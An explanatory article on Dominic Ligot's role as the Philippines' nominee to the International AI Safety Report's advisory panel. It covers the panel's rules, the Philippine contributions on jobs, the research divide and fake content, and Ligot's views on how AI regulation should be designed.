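# Dominic Ligot and the International AI Safety Report: the Philippines' nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel

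## The advisory panel, its rules and the Philippine seat

Dominic Vincent Ligot, known as "Doc", is a Filipino data scientist and entrepreneur who was the Philippine nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report surveys scientific research on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they may cause and the methods for limiting that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the project. The panel advises him, and governments nominate most of its members.

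Ligot founded CirroLytix, which offers AI training and consulting with a social purpose. He also founded AI and Data Ethics PH, an advocacy community concerned with how data and AI affect society. According to Global CIO Forum's *Dominic Vincent Ligot*, an undated speaker profile, he has nearly three decades of experience in fields including finance, public health, human rights and food security. He also helped lead Project SPARTA, a national data science education programme. Manila Bulletin's *A roadmap to transform the country from fast AI adopters* (2026) still describes him as the founder of CirroLytix.

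### From Bletchley Park to the report

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The UK then commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and provided a secretariat, hosted by its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). On 1 February 2024 the government renamed the project, which was first called the "State of the Science Report", and announced a panel of 32 members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The announcement, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, as one inspiration for the project's principles.

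The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors and came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The next report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. By then the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also had a seat on the panel.

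Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope of the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 report had covered.

### What a panel member may do

The panel's rules date from the day it was unveiled. Under the principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each nation that attended the Bletchley summit chooses its own representative, and Bengio has no say in the choice. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers who guide them.

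The Philippines' Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) nominated Ligot. The trade magazine SAMENA Trends (2025) carried a text from a DICT undersecretary's website that calls him the department's nominee and lists jobs, the global AI R&D divide and fake content as the subjects the Philippines raised.

Because governments choose its members, the panel is mixed. Most of the members listed in the interim report came from universities, research institutes or public bodies. Ligot was one of the few with a company affiliation, as was Japan's Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. Their presence is slightly odd, since Bengio wrote in the same report that the project had intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. Presumably the exclusion did not apply to people nominated by governments.

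The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice during the production of each report, with Bengio presiding. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. The rules also bar policy recommendations in the report.

Members have some influence before any draft exists. In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for comments that shaped the scope and for later comments on the full draft. The early stage probably matters more to a member who wants the report to cover a neglected subject, because it is hard to add a missing chapter by commenting on a finished draft. Bengio and colleagues described the panel's contribution to the 2026 edition more narrowly, as "technical feedback only".

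Outside the drafting, members will also share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's July 2025 notice on *International AI Safety Report* panel members.

### One comment, step by step

To illustrate the value of a seat, suppose a nominee reads a draft chapter on the reliability of AI systems and notices that nearly all the tests it cites used English. The nominee asks for a sentence warning that the results may not hold for Tagalog.

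The secretariat compiles this request with the comments of some thirty other members, and the writers look at the evidence. If they find good studies on the point, they may add the sentence. If they find little, they may leave the draft as it is, and the nominee can press the point at a panel meeting. Bengio and the secretariat must then try to bring the members to a consensus, and Bengio decides if they fail.

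Every member receives a near-final version of the report, and a member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules provide for no vote or veto, so a nominee cannot force the sentence in or delay publication.

The report does not make policy recommendations. If the nominee had asked for a line urging governments to require tests in Tagalog, the request would have failed, however good the arguments for it. A member whose main interest is regulation has to restate a regulatory concern as a claim about evidence before the report can include it.

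It is also hard to tell afterwards what a member achieved. A warning much like the invented one was published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a short update between the full editions, that developers and researchers run most evaluations only in English, which may lead to overestimates of what AI can do in other languages. The sentence cites supporting studies but does not show who, if anyone, asked for it. Accepted comments become part of the text without attribution, so the only ones readers can identify are rejected comments that a member chose to put on record.

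The UK government stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 report. This fits the rules if it means that governments did not control the text, since their nominees advise while Bengio and the writers decide. It is harder to accept if it means that no government nominee ever changed the text, because several panel members worked in ministries and at least one member has described getting a change made.

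### The Irish comparison

That member is Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who then worked at the national research funder. His work on the panel is the best documented of any member's, and it shows what the ordinary record of a member's work can look like.

The interim report ends with a "Differing views" section containing two notes, both from Seoighe. In one, he objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but feared that its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, weakening the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked that future editions assess generative AI's effects on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and cover regulatory approaches that might reduce such risks. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments before deployment, and called their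 absence a significant omission.

Eight months later, when the 2025 report appeared, Seoighe gave an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). He described himself as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts, including Barry O'Sullivan, Susan Leavy and Alan Smeaton. He said Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights, and that the team in the UK had dealt with the objection in later versions. This matches the note in the interim report, but Seoighe is the only source for the link between the objection and the revision.

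Seoighe said in the interview that Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, joined the core writing group, but in the published record Bengio lists her among the senior advisers. Either way, an Irish expert gained a formal place in the project beyond the country's panel seat.

Seoighe's description suggests that a panel member can contribute more than their own comments by gathering opinions at home and passing them on. The rules do not require this, and there is no comparable public account of which Filipino experts Ligot consulted, if any.

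Ligot recorded no differing view in the interim report, and the 2025 report has no "Differing views" section. The missing section does not prove that every member agreed with every line, because the rules also allow dissent in a footnote. The 2025 report also says that its contributors continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major.

The interim report's section on differing views has no entry from 31 of the original panel's 32 seats, including Ligot's. Little can be inferred from this, because a member with no recorded dissent may have had every comment accepted, lost some arguments and let them go, or commented very little.

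### The dates of the Philippine seat

The UK government first published a list of panel members on 1 February 2024. Its press release that day names only three of the 32, and Ligot is not one of them. The list has since changed, and the version now on the government's website dates from July 2025.

The earliest firm evidence of Ligot's membership is the interim report of May 2024, which lists "Dominic Ligot, CirroLytix (Philippines)" among the panel members. He may well have held the seat since February, because the panel was already complete when the government announced it. This earlier date is an inference, since some seats changed hands early and Kenya's entry in the interim report is labelled "interim".

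The 2025 report again lists Ligot with CirroLytix, this time under his full name. Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024. Ligot therefore served through at least the last months of work on the interim report and was the listed Philippine member for the full edition that followed.

The Philippine seat was open by 4 July 2025, when the UK government list showed it as "Awaiting nomination". The list contains clerical errors, such as giving the South Korean member the Nigerian member's job title, but this entry is unlikely to be one of them because Australia's has the same wording.

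No source gives a reason for the change. "Awaiting nomination" means only that the UK government had no current Philippine nominee to list. Ligot may have resigned, his term may have ended with the 2025 report, or the Philippines may have been planning to nominate him again.

An ordinary explanation is plausible because the 2024 rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each AI summit, and the Paris summit had taken place in February 2025. The Philippine seat was also one of six, out of 33, that changed between the 2025 report and the July list. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the OECD had new representatives, while Australia and the Philippines had none.

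Australia later filled its seat, which Bronwyn Fox had held for the 2025 report. Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO represented the country for the 2026 edition, according to the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, since updated).

The Philippines also appears to have filled its seat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists it among the countries with a nominee on the panel. The abstract puts the number of nominating nations at 29, which matches the number of countries listed, so the Philippines must be one of them. The country that dropped out was the United States. Unlike its predecessors, the 2026 report does not name the panel members and refers readers to the project's website for them, so it does not show whether the Philippines nominated Ligot again or chose someone else.

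Biographies are a poor guide to whether Ligot is still on the panel. The Global CIO Forum profile describes him as a current member, but it is undated, and speaker profiles often stay online after the posts they describe have ended. Its wording also suggests that it was written early. It uses the name "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety", which the UK government introduced in February 2024 and the project had changed by the time the interim report came out in May.

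## Three subjects the Philippines raised: jobs, the research divide and fake content

The most specific public account of what the Philippines contributed is *Strengthening AI Governance and Ethics in the Philippines*, posted on 19 February 2025 on the website of DICT undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue. According to the post, DICT "played a key role" in the report through Ligot, and the Philippine contributions centred on labour market risks, the global AI R&D divide (the gap between the few countries that research and build advanced AI and the rest) and the misuse of AI to generate fake content. SAMENA Trends reprinted this text, so the two count as one source. DICT's own site appears to have no separate release.

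Most of the post is about a training workshop that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, was holding for Philippine officials that week. The claim about Ligot takes up one paragraph near the end, which neither quotes him nor gives an example of his comments. No published record shows which passages of the report, if any, changed because of him. *AI Governance with Purpose* (2025), a later post on the same site, credits him more generally with bringing Philippine perspectives into the global scientific discussion.

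The wording of the February post suggests that its writer had the finished report at hand. The three subjects closely follow the titles of three sections in the report, and one of them, "Global AI R&D divide", was a new title in 2025. The subjects themselves predate the 2025 report, as the section titles in the three editions show.

| Subject | Interim report (2024) | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
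| Jobs | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Research divide | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |

The Philippines therefore cannot have introduced these subjects between the first two editions. Ligot may have asked for them in early 2024, when the panel commented on the report's scope, but other members may have too. Those from Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had similar reasons to raise the research divide. Ligot may also have asked for changes within the sections. Comparing the editions cannot show whether he did, but it does show what was added and which additions matter most to the Philippines.

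### Jobs

The interim report and the 2025 report both use estimates that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of current jobs in advanced economies and about 40% in emerging ones. The share is higher in advanced economies because more of their jobs consist of cognitive tasks such as writing, analysis and programming.

These figures count jobs that AI could affect, so they do not forecast job losses. A call-centre agent's job is affected whether software suggests her replies or a chatbot replaces her. The figure for emerging economies is an average that probably understates the exposure of a country with a large outsourcing industry, where many people do this kind of work for foreign clients.

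In the interim report, Bengio explained how AI could cause unemployment even if it created as many jobs as it destroyed. Displaced workers need time to retrain, may lack the skills for the new jobs, and cannot always move to where those jobs are. Many economists expected modest effects over the following decade, while some expected large ones within five to ten years. The interim report also warned that inequality between countries could grow if mainly advanced economies adopted AI.

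The 2025 report added that automation could remove the wage advantage that attracts outsourced work. Suppose a British retailer pays £15 an hour for a customer service agent at home and £5 for one in Manila. It sends the work abroad to save £10. If software can handle the same calls for £1, the retailer saves more by automating. Developing economies that export services could then lose an established route to growth. The report cites a study suggesting that the risk is greatest where many people work in outsourced IT services such as customer service, copywriting and online gig work.

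The interim report's labour section does not cover this mechanism. Of the additions on the three subjects, this addition is the most likely to reflect Philippine influence, but the evidence is weak because India's nominee had as much reason to ask for it, and the writers may have found the study unprompted.

The 2025 report also gives reasons for optimism. AI could make skilled workers in developing economies more productive and help them compete with better-paid people elsewhere for remote jobs. In one study, customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average. Research on several kinds of cognitive work has found that less experienced workers often gain the most.

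The effect of such a gain on employment depends on demand. If each agent handles 14% more calls, 88 agents can do the work of 100, and twelve jobs disappear unless cheaper service attracts more business. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs posted on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges having little data on AI adoption outside the United States, no comprehensive studies of long-term effects on jobs and wages, and limited evidence that retraining works.

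Estimates for the Philippines are rough too. According to Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*, a commentary on the country's AI policy, AI could remove up to 300,000 jobs from the outsourcing sector, or roughly 15% of the sector's jobs. This is an upper estimate, not the expected loss.

*The Philippines AI Imperative* (2026), another post on Batapa-Sigue's site, is more hopeful. It reports that AI-related vacancies in the Philippines doubled between 2021 and 2024 and that contact-centre agents already use AI for coaching. It predicts that AI will assist workers before it fully replaces them, provided institutions steer it that way. Without the number of vacancies, the doubling cannot be compared with a possible loss of 300,000 jobs.

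The 2026 report still has a section on labour markets. Bengio and colleagues write that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Philippine researchers have raised the same concern. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a state think tank, describes one of its webinars in *AI threatens entry-level jobs, exposes PH readiness gaps*. One expert at the webinar said of the government's digital plans that "the intent is there, but the implementation and budget allocation are not".

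### The research divide

The interim report described AI research and development as concentrated in Western countries and China. American institutions produced 54% of large language and multimodal models in 2022. Bengio listed obstacles for other countries, including the price of computing power, a shortage of skilled people, poor broadband and power cuts. He also noted a concern that systems used worldwide would mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western companies.

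The 2025 report's headline figure is that US developers produced 56% of notable general-purpose AI models in 2023. The two percentages count different sets of models, so the small rise does not show that the divide widened.

The cost of training the most advanced models is better evidence. It had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the report projected that it could reach $1 billion by 2027. Much of the money goes on specialised chips. In November 2024 a leading chip, Nvidia's H100, typically cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand would have cost $200 million to $300 million, not including buildings, electricity or staff.

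The harm comes from dependence on other countries. Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model build on "open-weight" models, which developers elsewhere have released for anyone to download. Those models were trained on relatively little text in non-Western languages and are less accurate in them. The researchers also often need partners in richer countries to get computing power and publish in leading venues. Many researchers eventually move to those countries, which leaves fewer people at home to build an alternative.

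Poorer countries take part in AI development, but often through low-level work. Both editions describe "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of labelling data and moderating content for technology companies. It provides income, but the 2025 report describes unstable contracts, erratic schedules and exposure to graphic material that can cause lasting trauma.

The International AI Safety Report found no proven remedy for the research divide. It was unclear whether new computing infrastructure would attract talent or stand unused for lack of experts, and the report found no evidence that training programmes lead to significant new models. The size of the divide is also uncertain because the usual measures count research in leading English-language journals and conferences. More encouragingly, India's concentration of skilled AI talent had grown by 263% since 2016.

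The Philippines is on the weaker side of this divide. In slides on the PIDS website, the law firm Gorriceta Africa Cauton & Saavedra (2025) placed the country at the tail end of the global AI supply chain, where it imports and uses AI rather than developing it. The firm argued that such countries have little bargaining power with the companies that build advanced systems.

Fulcrum describes allegations that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek routinely asserted China's "indisputable sovereignty" over the West Philippine Sea, waters that the Philippines also claims. Defence analysts treated this as a possible national security risk. The interim report raised its concern about Western companies, but a country that imports its AI has the same problem with any foreign supplier.

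Running powerful hardware locally is also expensive. Daily Guardian's *‘AI SANS RULES IS HARMFUL’* cites Eugene Rex Jalao of the University of the Philippines, who said the monthly electricity bill at its Diliman campus rose from 20,000 to 150,000 pesos after AI servers were installed. The first figure is very low for a whole campus, so he was presumably describing a single facility.

The global divide contains smaller ones. In *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines*, Bahuet (2026), who represents the United Nations Development Programme in the country, warned that uneven infrastructure, skills and governance could create a divide among countries in Asia and the Pacific. Within the Philippines, participants in the webinar that PIDS reported on heard that the capital region was much better prepared for AI than several regions with poor connectivity and weak institutions.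 PIDS's *Experts warn AI may deepen PH digital divide without urgent reforms* reports similar warnings from a policy conference, where experts called for better data systems, wider connectivity and safeguards.

### What remains of the divide in the 2026 report

Of the three subjects, only the R&D divide has no section of its own in the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's focus to frontier risks after extensive consultation. They reasoned that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

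The report gives this as a general reason and does not apply it to the divide, and a footnote on the dropped topics does not mention the divide. The omission fits the stated reason fairly well, because the concentration of AI development is better documented than many frontier risks. But the rising cost of frontier models is a main cause of the divide, so the divide is hard to separate from frontier AI.

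It is unclear whether anyone from the Philippines had a say in this decision. The contributor list gives February to July 2025 as the planning phase, and the Philippine seat was vacant by 4 July. Ligot may have commented before the vacancy, or a successor after it, but no such comment is on record.

The text still covers parts of the subject elsewhere, most clearly in a passage on adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also describe large gaps in performance between languages and cultures. In one study, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

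Adoption figures are a poor substitute for a section on research, however. A country whose people adopt AI quickly, as Manila Bulletin has said Filipinos do, could score well on adoption and remain just as dependent on foreign developers.

The material on costs is closer to the old section. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power alone for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. They also describe "distillation", which could help poorer countries. Developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give it advanced abilities at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one model this way for about $10,000, not counting its initial training.

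Distillation lets developers with less money catch up part of the way, but it cannot by itself put them in the lead, because it requires a stronger model to copy from. The dependence described in the 2025 report would therefore continue, though at a lower cost.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, made the most direct appeal on the subject in a foreword, where he called fair access to computing power and data essential for the Global South. A foreword expresses the views of the person who signs it, so his appeal does not replace the evidence in the 2025 report.

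### Fake content

The reports treat fake content as two problems, harm to individuals (such as fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent) and the manipulation of public opinion. The subject named in the February 2025 post matches the title of the section on individuals, but the post's reason for raising it, the country's "highly digital and social media-driven landscape", applies at least as well to public opinion.

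In the interim report, Bengio explained that AI increases both the number of scams and their quality. A criminal can clone a person's voice from recordings, telephone a relative and ask for an urgent money transfer. Language models can also write fluent, personalised messages in bulk, without the mistakes that used to give many scams away. One study found a 135% increase in new kinds of deceptive email in a sample of accounts between January and February 2023. ChatGPT became popular at about the same time, which suggests a link but does not prove one.

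The 2025 report stated more explicitly that harm was often reported but reliable statistics were lacking, partly because banks hesitate to disclose fraud and victims of sexual deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people) may stay silent out of embarrassment. In one UK survey, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. The survey measured exposure rather than harm, and counted only people who recognised the deepfakes they saw.

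Warning people about deepfakes has limited value. In one experiment, labels raised the share of participants who detected a deepfake video from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most still missed it. Detection also does little for victims of fake sexual images, because their reputations and relationships can stay damaged even after everyone knows the images are fake.

The evidence on public opinion is more contested. The 2025 report cites a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure its direct impacts. These generally found that fake news reached limited and concentrated groups. Some experts also think that distributing disinformation is harder than producing it, so cheaper production changes little. The report cautions that these findings do not show that people are resistant to manipulation. It also describes the "liars' dividend", which lets a politician dismiss a genuine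 recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

Philippine politicians treat the danger of fake content as established. House Speaker Dy said the country had firsthand experience of AI-driven disinformation that undermined trust in public institutions during elections and emergencies (Lalu, 2026). Dy pointed to a proposed Anti-Fake News and Disinformation Act, which a joint executive-legislative council had listed as a priority.

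According to Daily Guardian, the Philippines had the largest increase in deepfakes in the Asia-Pacific region, at 1,530%. This is the least reliable of the Philippine figures, because the newspaper gives neither a period nor a starting count. An increase from 10 cases to 163 would produce the same percentage as one from 10,000 to 163,000, so the figure doesn't show how common deepfakes are.

Bengio and colleagues kept sections on both problems in the 2026 report and reported that fakes had become harder to recognise. In one study, participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Detection software performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the tests researchers usually use to evaluate it.

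There was still no systematic data on how often such content causes harm. Laboratory studies had strengthened the case that AI can change people's minds. In one, conversations with AI shifted participants' beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other people. These studies make Dy's account of Philippine elections plausible, but evidence from outside the laboratory remained limited, so the size of the effect is unknown.

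## Ligot's views on how AI policy should be made

When the 2025 report came out, Ligot commented on how governments make AI policy, a subject the report makes no recommendations about. His remarks appeared in February 2025 on the website of DICT undersecretary Batapa-Sigue, so the department presumably chose which of his words to print. They are brief and include no examples or evidence. He says more about regulation in his later columns and an interview, where his views sometimes differ from what he said in February.

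### Who writes the rules

"When crafting AI policy teams, we need to seriously consider positionality," Ligot said. Positionality is the way a person's background and place in society shape what they notice and consider important. He warned that policies could otherwise "reinforce existing inequalities rather than solving them".

Suppose a committee drafts a rule on AI credit scoring, and all its members have salaries, bank accounts and good English. The rule requires lenders to explain every refusal by email and accept appeals online. An office worker refused by the software uploads her payslips and gets her loan. A street vendor who is also refused has no payslips, shares a phone with his family and cannot understand the email. The same rule applies to both, but it helps only the office worker. A committee member who had once sold food for a living might have noticed the problem.

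That "might" is the weak point of the argument, because one member's background doesn't guarantee that they know about everyone in a similar position or can influence the draft. A committee could also find the problem by checking who wins appeals. In its *Position Paper on House Bills*, the Philippine Commission on Human Rights recommends mandatory human rights impact assessments, which would look for such effects whoever drafted the rule. Positionality still matters in these assessments, because someone has to decide which groups to assess.

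The report's own procedure is a partial answer, because governments nominate the panel and so people from Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines read the drafts alongside people from richer countries. Few international AI projects manage this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

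But the panel's seats went to countries the UK had invited to its 2023 summit. The UK had invited Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, but not Vietnam or Thailand. Nationality is also only one part of a person's position, so a panel of professors and officials from thirty countries may include nobody who has labelled data for a living.

The argument applies to Ligot too, since his company sells AI training and consulting. His biography in *Stepping stones to better AI regulation in PH*, an undated Inquirer column that he probably wrote in 2024, also lists him as head of AI and research at the IT and BPM Association of the Philippines, the outsourcing industry's trade body. By his own standard, readers should know about these ties, though they don't make his preference for light regulation wrong.

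### Principles and data

Ligot also described a divide between policymakers, who favour "normative approaches" built on principles and guidelines, and scientists, who prefer data and experiments. "Both camps do not always speak the same language," he said.

A law might require hiring software to be "fair". Suppose an employer has 80 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from Manila and 100 from the provinces. Sixty of the Manila applicants are qualified, as are 20 of the provincial ones. If the software selects exactly the qualified applicants, it selects three times as many from Manila as from the provinces. If it selects 40 from each group, it rejects 20 qualified applicants and accepts 20 unqualified ones. The legislator may believe the word "fair" settled the matter, but the engineer cannot build the software until someone chooses between these meanings. Data can help measure the effects of each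 choice but cannot determine which one is right.

Ligot's division is too simple, though. Legislators commission statistics, and scientists rely on values when they choose what to measure. A team that tests a model only in English has decided whose problems count, perhaps without noticing.

Government nominees comment on the report while researchers are drafting it, and the two groups separate again after publication. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio explains that the interim report clarifies where scientists are uncertain or disagree, and that it omits policy recommendations because the governments asked it to. He said of the 2026 edition, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that the next step was up to policymakers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which he co-chairs, makes no recommendations either. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he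 founded, this is meant to keep the panel's work evidence-based and avoid politicising it.

This protects the science but leaves much of the translation undone. In the deepfake experiment that the 2025 report cites, warning labels roughly doubled the detection rate, but most participants still missed the fake. A legislator who wants mandatory labels can stress the first result, and an opponent can stress the second. The report cannot settle their dispute without making a recommendation, so Ligot's complaint still holds when governments write laws.

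### Soft or hard, one sector or all

Ligot said that regulating a rapidly evolving technology needs "a soft and domain-specific approach". He conceded the "allure" of "hard and horizontal approaches" and said the challenge was to find the right balance.

Soft regulation relies on guidance and voluntary standards, while hard regulation relies on binding law with penalties. Either kind can be domain-specific, applying to one sector such as health or finance, or horizontal, applying to all sectors. The International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* contrasts two of these four combinations: British regulators apply shared principles in their own sectors, while the EU has a "horizontal statute".

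| | Domain-specific | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | UK regulators' guidance for their own sectors | The voluntary AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) |
| Hard | A binding central bank rule on AI in lending | The EU's AI Act |

Ligot's remark covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. *Shaping the Future Responsibly* (2025), a proposal posted on Batapa-Sigue's website that July, uses the same two distinctions but calls for a mixture of all four cells.

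The speed at which AI changes is a reasonable argument for soft rules. Suppose a health regulator advises hospitals to test X-ray software on local patients before relying on it. If the software later starts drafting whole diagnoses, the regulator can revise its advice in weeks, while Congress might need years to amend a statute. But hospitals can ignore the advice without penalty.

Legislators can reduce the delay by passing a framework law, which sets binding duties and leaves the details to agencies. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason to do without statutes. It has little bearing on whether a law should cover one sector or all of them.

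Ligot later asked for binding law. In *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones*, Ligot (2025) urged Congress to update existing statutes on privacy, cybercrime, intellectual property and labour instead of passing an AI Act. He wanted a right to an explanation of automated decisions, human review of hiring and firing recommendations, and a duty on employers to retrain workers when they automate jobs. He complained that the National Privacy Commission's advice on AI remains "soft guidance" and wanted an amendment to make it enforceable.

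Ligot cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 as a warning. In his account, Congress tried to cover every online offence at once and produced overlaps, ambiguities and a libel provision that people have used against journalists.

These proposals are hard regulation, and they aren't strictly domain-specific either, because privacy and labour law cover banks, hospitals and call centres. In the earlier Inquirer column, Ligot called for "broad regulatory frameworks" and suggested combining several overlapping AI bills, though he left room for sector rules. He has not explained the difference. He may have changed his mind or may use the terms loosely.

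### The case for a general law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones. It also regulates general-purpose models directly, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks.

These models provide the best argument for horizontal rules. Schwab and colleagues explain that developers fix a model's capabilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A bank regulator and a health regulator would each see one product, and neither would be responsible for the underlying model. A general law can make the model's developer responsible.

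The argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones protect people unevenly. Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* makes this point about ASEAN's guides, which each member state may apply as it likes. At a June 2025 forum covered by Daily Guardian, Erika Fille Legara of the Education Center for AI Research said ethical principles were not enough without enforceable governance. The Commission on Human Rights wants a single "mother bill" with an independent oversight body.

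### The case against it for an importer

Yanro Ferrer, a lecturer who also drafts bills for a member of Congress, and the lawyer Edsel Tupaz make the opposing case in the Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026). They argue that the EU has its own developers and the institutions and market power to supervise developers, while the Philippines has almost none to supervise and may be unable to enforce its law against foreign ones. Duties copied from the EU would then go unenforced.

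Their example is a lending platform that builds its own credit-scoring model, supplies it to partner banks and uses it on its own borrowers. The platform is both a provider and a deployer, and they say it cannot be classified under the pending bills. They would instead attach duties to each activity. The platform would have to disclose that it scores borrowers, submit to audits when it supplies the model to a bank, and explain its decision when it refuses a loan. Existing agencies would enforce these duties, with the central bank, for example, covering lending and the labour department covering software that manages workers.

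This is a strong objection to copying the EU's rules for developers, but it doesn't support soft regulation. The duties would be binding, and a duty to explain refusals could apply in any sector. Ferrer and Tupaz also acknowledge that the EU's law covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

Ligot objects to strict AI regulation mainly because of its economic cost. In *The Philippines at an AI Crossroads* (Ligot, 2025), he warned that strict standards could slow adoption, especially among the startups and small firms behind much of the local enthusiasm. A month later, in *The AI Crossroads* (Ligot, 2025), he added that overly restrictive rules could keep Filipinos consumers of AI rather than producers. He offered no cost estimates. Regulation could worsen this problem, but the country is already mostly a consumer without such a law, for reasons that include the price of chips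 and a shortage of skilled people.

Importers may also benefit from European rules without copying them, though Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about this. One view is that developers must change the model itself to follow the EU's code of practice, and that making a different version for each market costs too much, so customers everywhere get the safer one. The other view is that only the paperwork differs, so a company can give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. If the second view is right, a Philippine law demanding the same documents would cost foreign developers little, since they have already written them, but a local startup would have to produce its own.

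Other countries that import AI have made opposite choices about AI-specific laws, so being an importer doesn't settle whether a country should have one. Australia considered such a law but decided to update existing laws instead, according to the University of Zurich. Ligot proposes a similar approach. Vietnam passed a comprehensive AI law, in force since March 2026, with risk tiers similar to the EU's. Much depends on whether existing agencies have the staff and powers to act, and on whether someone coordinates them. President Marcos's executive order of November 2026 created a council to do so.

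### Is the market evenly split?

Ligot said "the market is evenly split between these two philosophies". He did not say whether "the market" meant governments, companies or experts. He cited no figures, and no published count supports an even split.

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the closest thing to a count of government rules, and its results suggest that regulation is mostly soft. They examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that only 22% of provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Their data date from July 2026, almost eighteen months after Ligot's remark, and exclude the United States and China.

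The trend may run the other way. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation published three months after his remark, describes a shift from soft law to binding rules "at an unprecedented pace". But comprehensive laws were still unusual. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) describes South Korea as one of the few countries to have passed one.

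In the one available poll of Philippine opinion, 40 of 49 respondents at a University of the Philippines forum preferred a framework law to sectoral law (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, *Shaping the Blueprint*, 2026). The sample is small and consists of people who chose to attend a forum on an AI bill. Three of the panellists came from Ligot's company, CirroLytix, but the results do not show whether or how they voted.

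Southeast Asia is closest to his description. Vietnam has an AI law, and Malaysia and Thailand are drafting their own, while Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and Indonesia has mostly managed AI sector by sector. Ligot may have been giving his impression of such debates, which is reasonable in a passing comment but isn't evidence of an even split.

### The August 2025 interview

In *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact*, an interview with the website Financial Adviser, Ligot (2025) was asked about global advisory panels and his work with UN bodies. He replied, "I'm often the only Filipino in the room, and I feel that weight." He also felt proud, because it meant that Filipino voices were being heard. The remark would fit a panel with one seat per country, but he did not name Bengio's panel and may have meant others.

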